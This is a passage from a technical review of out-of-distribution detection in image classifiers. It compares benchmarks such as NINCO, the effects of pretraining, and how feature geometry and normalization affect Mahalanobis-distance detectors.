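This contamination penalizes good detectors. Suppose that 60 of the 100 images in a test set contain a known object. A perfect detector, set to accept 95% of ID images, would reject the 40 real outliers and accept about 57 of the other 60, for an FPR95 of 57%. A worse detector that misses small or half-hidden objects would reject many of those 60 and get a better score. In real examples from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a ViT confidently recognized a pole beside an empty desert road and some oranges behind a flying fox, which counted as errors. A ResNet-50 had low confidence on both images, which counted as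 correct detection, although its top prediction for the second was a squirrel monkey.

Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered the FPR95 of a ViT by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6 with MSP. On Places the drops were 26.3 and 19.6 points. Contamination had therefore made both methods look worse and hidden part of Mahalanobis distance's advantage over MSP. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) compared the full and cleaned sets using a much stronger network, EVA02-L. Cleaning lowered its average FPR95 over the eleven sets from 22.6% to 12.2%, and its FPR95 on Species from 40.2% to 15.1%.

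The contamination of SSB-hard also affects the DINOv3 comparison, which used that set as one of its two harder tests. Only 200 ImageNet classes were known in that comparison, so the contaminated share was probably well below 41.6%. But any known objects left in the set would have lowered the largest model's score the most. The smaller gain on SSB-hard is therefore even weaker evidence against the possibility that the larger models simply retained more about the outliers.

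### NINCO and the kind of pretraining

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to replace the flawed sets. They inspected the candidate images alongside a ViT's top five predictions, which helped them keep the 1,000 known classes in mind. Most of NINCO's 64 classes are species of wildlife, and the others include foods, household objects and scenes. They left out anything that fits even one keyword of an ImageNet class. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet's class has "orangutan" among its keywords, even though it also carries the scientific name of the Bornean species. They chose the 64 classes to be varied and difficult, so the classes are not a random sample of what a classifier might encounter.

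They then tested 26 ImageNet classifiers with eleven detection scores and averaged FPR95 over the 64 classes. With MSP, FPR95 fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. This relationship disappeared when they used the best-performing score for each model, which nearly always used the features directly. The models trained only on ImageNet then all did about equally well, whatever their accuracy, and most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did clearly better.

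The difference is clearest in a BiT ResNet, which had only 82% accuracy and an ordinary MSP result. But it beat every model trained only on ImageNet when scored with ViM, which combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the known data. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K had improved the model's features in a way that its accuracy did not show.

More pretraining data did not have the same effect. The survey included four transformers pretrained with CLIP and an EfficientNet trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images. These five were among the most accurate of the 26 models, but they detected outliers surprisingly badly. Both pretraining collections are more than 20 times as large as ImageNet-21K, so the results fit an explanation based on labels better than one based on data scale. The EfficientNet learned from JFT through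 noisy-student training, in which an ImageNet classifier supplies the labels, so it never had to learn any category outside the known 1,000. However, the five models' training recipes also differ from those of the ImageNet-21K group, so the survey can't establish that labels made the difference.

Bitterwolf and colleagues split NINCO by whether ImageNet-21K contains the class and saw no marked difference in the benefit, so labels for the outlier classes are probably not the reason for it. Pretraining on a class was also not enough to detect it. Their best detector, a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K and scored with Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals, usually as sea lions. An ImageNet-21K classifier of the same type labeled 92% of those pictures "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion". The distinction was therefore available after pretraining, but either fine-tuning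 or the distance failed to preserve it. The detector also accepted 84% of the donuts, which it tended to confuse with bagels.

### Black, white and gray images

Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black, plain gray and noise. They call these unit tests, after the checks programmers run on software, and a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. A covered or broken camera can produce such images, so a detector that accepts them has little practical value even if it does well on wildlife.

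Three of the best detectors (Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM) each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 models. Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and gray image on a ConvNeXt, with or without ImageNet-21K pretraining, but rejected all of them on the pretrained ViT. Cosine similarity to the class means, which ignores the length of the feature vector, failed several tests on only seven models.

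Far outliers are therefore not always easier to detect than near ones. A distance measure can separate a photograph of an unfamiliar spider from the known classes and still place a black rectangle among them. Average performance on natural photographs does not reveal this failure.

### A survey of 296 vision transformers

*How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) held more constant than the previous survey. It scored 296 ViTs, all of the mid-sized ViT-B type, on NINCO and the unit tests. Another group had produced 222 of them in a single planned experiment. That group pretrained transformers on ImageNet or ImageNet-21K with different settings for augmentation, dropout and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), then fine-tuned each one on ImageNet at two learning rates. The other 74 all started from one CLIP checkpoint and differed only in their fine-tuning,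 except for some that average the weights of several others.

With Mahalanobis distance, the best ImageNet-21K models had an FPR95 below 30% on NINCO. With the maximum logit, the classifier's largest output before the softmax, models with the same pretraining ranged from about 45% to 60%. On the fine-tuned CLIP models, scores based on features commonly had an FPR95 above 90%. A score unrelated to novelty would have an FPR95 of 95%, so these scores were almost useless. The maximum logit worked best for the CLIP models, but in many cases these models were at most slightly better than models trained only on ImageNet.

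The CLIP result is striking, but it is weak evidence about other CLIP models because all 74 models are variants of one checkpoint. They were also fine-tuned differently from the other 222 models. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP training, which compares directions by cosine similarity, arranges features in a way that suits Mahalanobis distance poorly. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance also did poorly on the frozen CLIP ViT-G, which is consistent with this explanation, but with that model the relative version recovered most of the lost performance on CIFAR.

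The planned part of the survey isolates the effect of the fine-tuning learning rate. Among the ImageNet-21K models, raising it from 0.01 to 0.03 made little difference on NINCO, where the best pretrained checkpoints stayed at around 30%. On the unit tests, most checkpoints fine-tuned at the lower rate accepted almost none of the synthetic images, but every checkpoint fine-tuned at the higher rate accepted at least 30%. Some of the networks that failed had accuracies above 84%, among the highest in the survey, while others with only about 79% passed nearly perfectly. Choosing a model by its accuracy and NINCO score could therefore easily lead to one that accepts synthetic images such as a black screen.

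Müller and Hein also scored the ImageNet-21K checkpoints before fine-tuning. The best had an FPR95 of about 40% on NINCO, lower than any score achieved on the CLIP or ImageNet-only models, but these checkpoints failed the unit tests. Fine-tuning improved detection with Mahalanobis distance for every checkpoint. Adaloglou and colleagues found that fine-tuning made detection on NINCO worse, but they scored the frozen networks through a linear layer trained on ImageNet's labels. Without that layer, the distance is computed on features that still separate thousands of irrelevant categories.

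### Cars, textures and aerial photographs

ImageNet-21K may look so good in these surveys partly because ImageNet is the known dataset. In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024) used five other datasets, covering textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models, and everyday objects in six visual styles. They split each dataset's classes at random into known and unknown, so that known and unknown images came from the same source. The table shows their average AUROCs in percent for frozen backbones with the kNN score. They normalized the features of the supervised backbones, which improved those backbones' results considerably.

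| Pretraining | Backbone | Weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, labels | ViT-B | 86 million | 70.5 |
| ImageNet, DINO | ViT-B | 86 million | 73.0 |
| ImageNet-21K, labels | ViT-L | 307 million | 70.7 |
| ImageNet-21K, labels | BiT ResNet | 380 million | 76.7 |
| 142 million images, DINOv2 | ViT-L | 307 million | 79.8 |

The models in the first two rows share an architecture and training images, and the one trained without labels did better. Compared with the first row, the third uses about eleven times as many labeled images and a much larger transformer, and scores 0.2 points higher. Labels for 21,000 everyday categories may be of little use for telling one car model from another. But BiT, trained on the same images, scored six points higher than the large transformer, so the dataset alone doesn't determine the result in this survey either.

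Fine-tuning raised DINOv2 from 79.8% to 88.6%. It also narrowed the gap between the best small-scale and the best large-scale pretraining, from as much as 10 points with frozen backbones to less than six. When Cappio Borlino and colleagues used ImageNet as the known data with easier, far outliers, fine-tuning no longer helped DINOv2. The frozen network reached 92.5% by comparing each image with the class means, while the best fine-tuned version reached 90.4%.

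### Newer backbones and a harder test

Rozumnyi and colleagues report the most recent NINCO results, covering eight backbones and 21 detection scores. They also built a new test from ImageNet's labeling errors. An earlier project had reexamined all 50,000 validation images and found no valid class for 2,597. Trained annotators reviewed these with the help of a language model's descriptions and reverse image search, and found 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labeled "electric ray".

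The table gives each model's accuracy on corrected ImageNet labels and the FPR95 of its best score on each test. All figures except the weights are percentages. The two DINO backbones are frozen, with a linear layer on top, and the others are fully trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Backbone | Pretraining | Weights | Accuracy | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None beyond ImageNet | 26 million | 84.9 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
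| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K labels | 88 million | 89.2 | 32.0 | 73.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K labels | 89 million | 89.1 | 26.3 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K labels | 87 million | 89.3 | 24.2 | 69.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Masked images, then ImageNet-21K labels | 198 million | 90.3 | 17.0 | 67.8 |
| EVA02-L | Masked images, then ImageNet-21K labels | 305 million | 91.5 | 16.9 | 65.0 |
| DINOv2-g | 142 million images, no labels | 1.1 billion | 89.1 | 29.3 | 68.7 |
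| DINOv3-7B | 1.7 billion images, no labels | 6.7 billion | 90.1 | 18.1 | 64.4 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because picking the best of 21 scores requires knowing the outliers, but they still suggest that both scale and labels help. Pretraining without labels can evidently produce detectors as good as the best supervised ones, but in this table it took far more weights and images. DINOv3 is about equal to ConvNeXtV2-L on NINCO, but it has nearly 34 times as many weights and learned from over a hundred times as many images. EVA02-L did best on NINCO, using a length-normalized Mahalanobis distance, even though it learned from targets derived from a CLIP model. So some influence from CLIP need not harm distance-based detection, at least when the model is then trained on ImageNet-21K labels.

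Pretraining helps less on the new test, Fi-ImageNet-1k. From ResNet-50 to the best backbone, FPR95 falls by 42.5 points on NINCO but by only 15.8 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, where every detector accepts most of the outliers. With 655 images, the margin of error is just under four points, so the differences among the top few models mean little. The images are difficult because people had already mistaken them for members of a known class. ImageNet's training set probably contains similar mistakes, and if so, these classifiers have learned to treat some such objects as known.

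The choice of score still matters with the largest backbone, DINOv3-7B, where plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 93.0% of the new outliers and a relative, length-normalized version accepted 64.4%. Barkley and colleagues' conclusion that the choice matters less as backbones grow does not hold on this test.

Results from the CLIP-style models suggest that the features hold more information than the scores use. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave SigLIP 2 the names of the 522 outlier classes as alternatives to the known ones, its FPR95 was 6.0%. A real detector wouldn't have those names, but a language model can guess similar ones. With about 20 guessed names for each known class, the FPR95 was 51.3%, lower than for any of the supervised models.

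### Accuracy as a predictor

The three most accurate backbones in that table are also the three best on NINCO. However, they are also larger than most of the others, and the four models with accuracies between 89.1% and 89.3% differ by almost eight points in FPR95. Accuracy is convenient because it can be measured without outliers, but several studies have found that how well it predicts detection performance depends on the detection score and on how the model gained its accuracy.

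MSP's AUROC rises with classifier accuracy partly because MSP distinguishes correctly classified ID images from outliers better than it does misclassified ones. Krumpl and colleagues measured the two groups separately. Averaged over 56 networks, the AUROC was 90.72% for correctly classified images and 67.70% for misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the share of ID images in each group, so raising accuracy from 76% to 86% would add 2.3 points even if the network became no better at recognizing outliers. For the kNN score, the two figures were 89.13% and 83.96%, and the same change would add only half a point.

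All 56 networks were ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, so architecture and data can't explain the differences between them. They varied in augmentation, loss, training schedule and adversarial training (training on pictures altered to make the network misclassify them). Averaged over 21 scores and eight outlier sets, detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 for networks below that level and −0.08 for those above it. Most of the networks below it were adversarially trained, which lowers accuracy, so the improvement may not hold for other low-accuracy classifiers. The particular pairing of network and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone.

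Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, traced one such decline to its causes. The torchvision library offers two versions of ResNet-50, one trained with an older recipe and one with a newer recipe. The newer version is almost five points more accurate but much worse at detecting outliers with most detection scores. They trained smaller networks on a 200-class ImageNet subset, adding one ingredient of the new recipe at a time. Longer training, weight averaging and extra image alterations had little effect. The decline came from label smoothing and from mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels.

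Label smoothing and mixup both discourage the network from producing very large outputs, and they lower the outputs for known images more than for outliers. If the maximum logit drops from 20 to 12 for a typical known image and from 12 to 10 for an outlier, the gap shrinks from 8 to 2. To test whether the last layer caused the harm, Xiong and colleagues froze the newer network's features and retrained only that layer, without smoothing or mixup. The table gives AUROCs in percent for ImageNet. NNGuide combines the classifier's outputs with similarity to the nearest neighbors.

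| Score | Older recipe | Newer recipe | Newer, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 83.02 | 72.84 | 83.08 |
| NNGuide | 86.68 | 65.77 | 77.54 |
| kNN | 80.64 | 79.91 | 79.91 |

Retraining one layer fully restored the maximum logit's performance. NNGuide regained only about half of what it had lost, so the features had probably become slightly worse too, though kNN was never much affected. This helps reconcile the result with that of Winkens and colleagues, who found that label smoothing added 10 points on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. They used a Gaussian score on the features, which can benefit from tighter clusters and doesn't depend on the size of the outputs.

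The surveys mostly agree on how accuracy relates to detection once output-based and feature-based scores are considered separately. For output-based scores, accuracy is a fair guide among models with similar training. Müller and Hein found a rank correlation of 0.88 between accuracy and detection with the maximum logit for transformers trained only on ImageNet. Accuracy is misleading when it comes from smoothing or mixup. Distances are less sensitive to such training recipes, but accuracy is also a weaker predictor of how well they will work. Accuracy on the pretraining task, measured before any fine-tuning, was a better guide for Mahalanobis distance. Among ImageNet-21K models with strong weight decay and the lower learning rate, it had a rank correlation of −0.72 with FPR95 on NINCO.

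No single score was best everywhere, and you can't tell from a network's accuracy which score to choose for it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked many scores on convolutional networks and fine-tuned ViTs for four datasets of small images. On the convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best against near outliers, while distance-like scores caught up as the outliers got farther away. On the ViTs, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly the main directions of the known data reconstruct a feature vector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that these rankings tracked the geometry of the features even after controlling for performance on the known classes.

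## Why feature geometry decides whether a distance works

A distance score can detect an outlier only if the outlier's features differ from those of the known data and the distance gives enough weight to the directions in which they differ. If a backbone's features meet only the first condition, they look poor even though another distance formula would work well on them.

### Small variances and large weights

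Mahalanobis distance, written as $\sum_d l_d^2/\lambda_d$, divides the squared deviation $l_d^2$ along each direction by the variance $\lambda_d$ of the known data in that direction. A deviation of 1 along a direction with variance 1 adds 1 to the score, while a deviation of 0.1 along a direction with variance 0.001 adds 0.01/0.001 = 10. The smaller deviation adds more because it is over three standard deviations from the mean, which is rare for known pictures.

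The drawback is that every direction adds 1 on average to a known picture's squared distance, however little that direction has to do with novelty. With the 768 features of a ViT-B/16, a typical known picture has a squared distance of about 768. If the features are Gaussian, the squared distances have a standard deviation of about 39. An outlier five standard deviations out along a single direction gains only 25, which is less than that standard deviation.

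Ren and colleagues showed the problem with simulated features of 1,024 dimensions. Two known classes had means of −1 and 1 along the first dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the outliers had means of −3 and 3. The other 1,023 dimensions were noise with the same distribution for known points and outliers. A typical outlier is eight standard deviations from the nearest class along the first dimension, which adds about 64 to its score. But the noise adds about 1,023 to every score, with a standard deviation of 45, so Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 83.13%. Relative Mahalanobis distance reached 100% because its subtraction cancels the 1,023 noise terms, leaving average scores of about 0 for known points and 56 for outliers.

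A Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 behaved similarly. CIFAR-10 pictures differed from known pictures along the 120 directions of largest variance but resembled them along the rest. AUROC was 74.98% with the ordinary distance and 81.08% with the relative one. Using only the 76 leading directions, the number that worked best on this test, gave 79.72%.

But low-variance directions sometimes carry useful signal. When Janiak and colleagues recomputed the distance from parts of the spectrum, a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K detected outliers best using mainly its low-variance directions. Sehwag and colleagues had also found that the high-variance directions were the least useful in contrastive features. The useful directions differ between backbones, and the variances alone don't identify them.

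Small variances are also hard to estimate, and an error in one distorts every deviation along that direction. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, simulated two Gaussian classes and added dimensions while keeping the outliers at a fixed distance from one class. At 1,000 dimensions, with 1,000 training points per class, Mahalanobis distance did no better than guessing, while a score based on the local density of training points stayed above 80%. The problem should be milder on ImageNet, where a shared covariance matrix is estimated from 1.28 million images.

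### Why relative distance helps frozen backbones most

A backbone pretrained on millions of varied images encodes a lot of information that does not distinguish the known classes. This information acts like the noise dimensions in the simulation, and relative distance largely cancels it. Fine-tuning on the known classes seems to remove much of it from the features, so there is less for the subtraction to cancel.

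Ren and colleagues' results fit this account. The table gives AUROCs in percent, first for ordinary Mahalanobis distance and then for relative Mahalanobis distance. BERT is a language model trained to fill in missing words, and for the DNA test Ren and colleagues trained a version on DNA sequences.

| Backbone and test | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 67.2 / 79.9 | 94.4 / 93.1 |
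| BERT, requests to a virtual assistant | 75.5 / 92.0 | 97.9 / 97.6 |
| BERT, DNA of unfamiliar bacteria | 48.5 / 60.4 | 55.9 / 72.0 |

Relative distance added 12 to 17 points on every frozen backbone here. After fine-tuning, it helped only on DNA, where the ordinary distance was unstable. With a small convolutional network, the ordinary distance's AUROC reached 66.19% early in training and then fell to 53.10%, even though the network's accuracy was still rising.

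Janiak and colleagues found the same pattern with ImageNet as the known data. They tested more than 20 transformers from the ViT, DeiT3, BEiTv2, MAE, EVA02, CLIP and DINOv2 families. Their five outlier sets were NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImages-O (varied web photographs). The table gives the average FPR95 in percent for some of the mid-sized models.

| Backbone | Ordinary | Relative |
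|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21K labels | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| EVA02, ImageNet-21K labels | 56.5 | 36.7 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| DINOv2, no labels | 33.8 | 41.4 |

With relative distance, EVA02 did better without ImageNet fine-tuning than with it. With the ordinary distance, it would have seemed to need fine-tuning badly. The frozen CLIP ViT-G also did far better on CIFAR with relative distance than with the ordinary distance, which is consistent with the same explanation.

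DINOv2 is a clear exception. In its features, outliers may stand out along directions in which ImageNet's classes hardly differ, and relative distance discards those directions. Training without labels can't fully explain the exception, because an EVA02 model trained only on masked images improved from 53.4% to 44.0% with relative distance.

### Why the length of a feature vector matters

The Mahalanobis score also assumes that every class has the same spread. *Mahalanobis++* traces many of the score's failures to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary far more within and between classes than this assumption allows.

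Suppose two classes spread over the same range of angles, but one has feature vectors twice as long. That class then has twice the standard deviation and four times the variance, say 4 against 1. If the classes are equally common, the shared variance is 2.5. An outlier two standard deviations from the mean of the short-feature class is at distance 2, so its score is 2²/2.5 = 1.6. An ordinary member of the long-feature class, one standard deviation from its mean, is also at distance 2 and gets the same score. If each class had its own variance, the scores would be 4 for the outlier and 1 for the ordinary member.

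Dividing every feature vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance removes this source of error. In SwinV2-B, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, normalization cut a measure of the mismatch between the class variances and the shared variance from 0.26 to 0.12. Before normalization, the detector regularly mistook outliers with short features for known classes. Detection improved when Mueller and Hein lengthened the outliers' features and got worse when they shortened them.

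Short features also help explain why a black or plain gray image can score as familiar. Such images contain little variation and often produce weak activations. With the ordinary distance, a SwinV2 failed 10 of Bitterwolf and colleagues' 17 synthetic tests, and a CLIP-pretrained ViT failed 14. Both passed all 17 after normalization.

Over 44 ImageNet classifiers and the five outlier sets that Janiak and colleagues used, normalization lowered the mean FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9%. Relative distance improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9%. The most extreme case was a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5%, no better than guessing, to 44.5%. Contrastive losses compare only the directions of feature vectors, so they do not directly constrain their length.

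Normalization helped all but three of the 44 models. Two of the exceptions were ViTs from the family that had given the best Mahalanobis results in earlier surveys, and their feature lengths already varied about as much as expected under a Gaussian. On NINCO, the mid-sized ViT from this family had an FPR95 of 31.3% without normalization, while SwinV2-B had 58.2%. With normalization, SwinV2-B also reached 31.3%. Both models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and the 27-point gap between them without normalization is a poor measure of how much each had learned about images.

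The advantage of pretraining, by contrast, remains. *Mahalanobis++* includes several architectures both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. This table lists their average FPR95s in percent, first for the ordinary distance and then for the normalized one.

| Architecture | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 46.3 / 37.5 | 25.0 / 21.0 |
| DeiT3-B | 51.5 / 46.7 | 39.8 / 32.5 |
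| SwinV2-B | 47.9 / 40.1 | 41.6 / 26.7 |

With normalized features, pretraining adds 13 to 17 points for all three models. Without normalization, the apparent benefit ranges from 6 points for SwinV2-B to 21 for ConvNeXtV2-B. Poor feature geometry hid more than half of SwinV2-B's gain from pretraining.

### Predicting detection from the known data

Janiak and colleagues looked for a way to predict, from the known data alone, whether a distance will work on a backbone. They settled on the product of two properties of that data.

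Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data varies around a typical point. If doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbors, the data there is roughly two-dimensional, and if it takes in eight times as many, roughly three-dimensional. The estimate uses the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ from a point to its $k$ nearest neighbors, with $k=50$, and then averages over the dataset:

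$$m(z)=-\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

The within-class spectral slope describes how unevenly the pictures of a class vary across directions. Janiak and colleagues sort the within-class variances from largest to smallest, plot their logarithms against their rank, and fit a straight line with slope $s$. If $|s|$ is 0.01, each variance is about 1% smaller than the one before. Over 768 directions, the largest is then more than 2,000 times the smallest.

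Backbones with a lower product $m|s|$ tended to have a lower FPR95, with the ordinary, label-free and relative distances alike. The role of the slope is fairly easy to understand. If $\delta$ is a picture's deviation from the mean and $p_d$ is the share of its squared length that falls along direction $d$, then

$$\mathrm{MD}=\lVert\delta\rVert^2\sum_d\frac{p_d}{\lambda_d}$$

Suppose a picture's squared deviation totals 1 and lies entirely along directions of variance 1. Dividing the squared deviation along each direction by its variance and adding the results gives 1. If 1% of the squared deviation moves to a direction of variance 0.001, the sum rises to about 11. A steep spectrum therefore makes the scores of known pictures erratic, which raises the threshold needed to accept 95% of them and lets more outliers pass.

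Janiak and colleagues also describe the product as a trade-off, in which data with few local dimensions needs compact classes and data with many can have looser ones. This fits their result badly, because they treat a steep slope as a sign of compact classes. The trade-off would therefore favor a high product, but they found that a low product goes with better detection. They also compared dozens of geometric measures on only about 20 backbones, many from the same families. The product needs testing on new backbones before anyone relies on it to choose a backbone.

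They then used the product $m|s|$ to choose how strongly to normalize the features. They replace each feature vector $z$ with $z/\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$, so $\beta=0$ leaves it unchanged and $\beta=1$ gives it length one. At $\beta=0.5$, vectors of length 4 and 16 shrink to lengths 2 and 4, so some of the difference remains. For each backbone, they computed $m|s|$ at values of $\beta$ from −2 to 2 using only known data, and chose the $\beta$ at the curve's most pronounced turning point. This point is usually a maximum, even though a low product is the better sign when comparing backbones. They acknowledge that a pattern across models need not hold within one.

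| Average FPR95 over 21 backbones | No normalization | Length one | Chosen $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mahalanobis | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 38.3 | 37.5 | 37.3 |

Choosing $\beta$ improves little on setting it to 1. With the ordinary distance, the chosen value beat both fixed settings on 10 of the 21 backbones. Its main use may be to avoid the increase in errors that normalization sometimes causes. On a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet, normalizing to length one raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen $\beta$ kept it at 35.8%. The chosen $\beta$ did not prevent the increase on a large EVA02, where FPR95 was 40.2%, compared with 37.0% without normalization.

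### How training discards the directions that matter

Reweighting can't recover a difference that the features no longer contain. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) analyze how a classifier loses such differences when all its training pictures come from one visual domain, such as microscope slides or satellite images.

In their linear example, two classes differ only along a direction $a$. The classifier trains with weight decay, which penalizes every nonzero weight. Weights that respond to anything other than $a$ raise the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best solution sets them to zero. If the classes lie around (1,0) and (−1,0), the network might compute twice the first coordinate and ignore the second. An outlier at (1,5) then gets the feature value 2, the same as a typical member of the first class. Winkens and colleagues had pointed out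 that supervised training does not reward keeping the second coordinate, and in this example weight decay also penalizes keeping it.

Real networks came close to this. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on eight single-domain datasets and measured the effective rank of their features, which is roughly the number of directions along which the features vary. For six of the datasets, the effective rank was within about 15% of the number of known classes. A network trained on six types of colon tissue had 2,048 features, but they varied along about five directions.

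The extreme case is neural collapse, in which all pictures of a class converge on one point and the class means are equally far apart. Whether this helps or hurts detection depends on where outliers land. *MahaVar* relies on outliers falling between the classes. A known picture is close to one class mean and far from the others, so its distances to the class means vary widely, while an outlier's distances tend to be more alike. Adding this variation to the normalized Mahalanobis score improves detection. The pattern is weaker for a ViT-B on ImageNet, partly because 1,000 equally spaced means need at least 999 dimensions and the network's features have 768. If outliers land on a class mean, as in the linear example, neither score can detect them.

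Yang and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned features on pictures from other domains and on new classes from the same domain. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent over the eight datasets, all with Mahalanobis distance. Like Zhang and colleagues, they count rejected known pictures, rather than accepted outliers, as false positives.

| Backbone | Other domains | New classes, same domain |
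|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 25.6 | 70.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S, fine-tuned | 22.3 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S, frozen | 1.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-50, guided by DINOv2 | 13.9 | 59.1 |

The frozen DINOv2 recognized other domains almost perfectly but was poor at recognizing a new class within the domain. Fine-tuning improved its detection of new classes but removed much of its sensitivity to other domains. Later training on a narrow set of classes can therefore discard features learned in broad pretraining.

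The ResNet in the last row was also trained to predict what remained of the frozen DINOv2 features after removing the directions that separate the known classes. This preserved some of the information that training on labels alone would have discarded, and it helped detect both kinds of outlier.

The frozen features may be better than the 81.2% suggests, because Yang and colleagues did not test relative Mahalanobis distance. That distance often fixes poor results from a frozen backbone, although it made DINOv2 worse on ImageNet. The fine-tuned networks also kept some of their sensitivity. In 38 of 40 comparisons, outliers still deviated more than known pictures did in directions other than those that separate the classes.

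### Do distances answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A distance measures whether a picture's features are unusual, but the user wants to know whether the picture comes from a different source or class. A picture can meet one of these conditions without the other, and they argue that no adjustment to the score will fix this.

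A distance can fail because known and novel images share the same features. A ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified them with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs, which it had not been trained on, almost completely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The network's training had not required it to learn how dogs differ from cats.

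The other failure is that the features may contain the difference, but the detector has no way to identify which directions hold it. Li, Lu and colleagues used the outliers themselves to choose how many principal directions to keep for four ImageNet classifiers, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that best revealed one set of outliers made detection of others worse. They also found that relative distance helped little or not at all on their ViTs, which had been trained on ImageNet's classes.

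Fitting the known data more accurately does not solve the problem either. Replacing the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features step by step with one that treats all directions alike made the Gaussians fit the known data less and less well, but steadily improved detection of near outliers.

Pretraining is a good answer to the first failure. Training on millions of varied pictures encourages a network to separate dogs from cats, even if a later user's known classes include only cats. Li, Lu and colleagues accept that pretraining over many classes generally helps, but they stress that some error remains. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet pictures from those of ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from other ImageNet-21K categories, using examples of both. Even with features from the giant DINOv2 model, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect. They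 call this error irreducible, but it is a limit only for linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might do better. A loss of 5 points is also modest for a practical detector. The larger problem was that the best of six ordinary scores remained well below this classifier, even on the largest models.

The second failure is harder for pretraining to address, because richer features record more differences of every kind. A pencil drawing of a cat may lie further from photographs of cats than a photograph of a fox does. A user who wants a cat classifier to handle drawings would call the drawing known and the fox novel, but these distances would rank the drawing as more novel. A user checking for a faulty camera might want that ranking. Li, Lu and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model of how common each breed is would rate any dog about 100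 times as unusual as any cat, which doesn't help find other species. Labels and class names are valuable partly because they indicate which differences the user cares about.

Their own remedy is to estimate the probability that a picture comes from a different source. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{novel})}{p(x\mid\text{known})}$$

and the numerator requires some assumption about what novel pictures look like. Any detector has to make one, so the objection counts against every method to some degree and not just against distances. Broad pretraining can be seen as an informal way of supplying it, since the network has learned to separate the kinds of things that appear in its pretraining data. The assumption is then only as good as the match between that data and the outliers. Among 54 ImageNet classifiers that Li, Lu and colleagues tested with MSP, the best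 ViTs and ConvNeXts had pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. Their AUROC on those pictures jumped, with hardly any difference in accuracy.

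## Tests of overlap between pretraining data and test outliers

The ImageNet-21K networks that did so well on ImageNet-OOD may have better features in general, or they may have benefited from seeing the same kinds of object during pretraining. Both explanations fit nearly every result for a pretrained backbone. A few studies have looked at overlap more directly, but none retrained a backbone without the outlier classes, so the evidence is still indirect.

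### Shared images, shared classes and shared style

Pretraining data can overlap with test outliers in the images themselves, in the classes they show, or only in visual style. SSB-hard's images come from ImageNet-21K, so a backbone pretrained on all of ImageNet-21K has trained on the test images. Deleting duplicates removes this overlap but leaves any overlap in classes. For example, ImageNet-21K contains many truck images that are not in CIFAR-10, and a network can learn what trucks look like from them.

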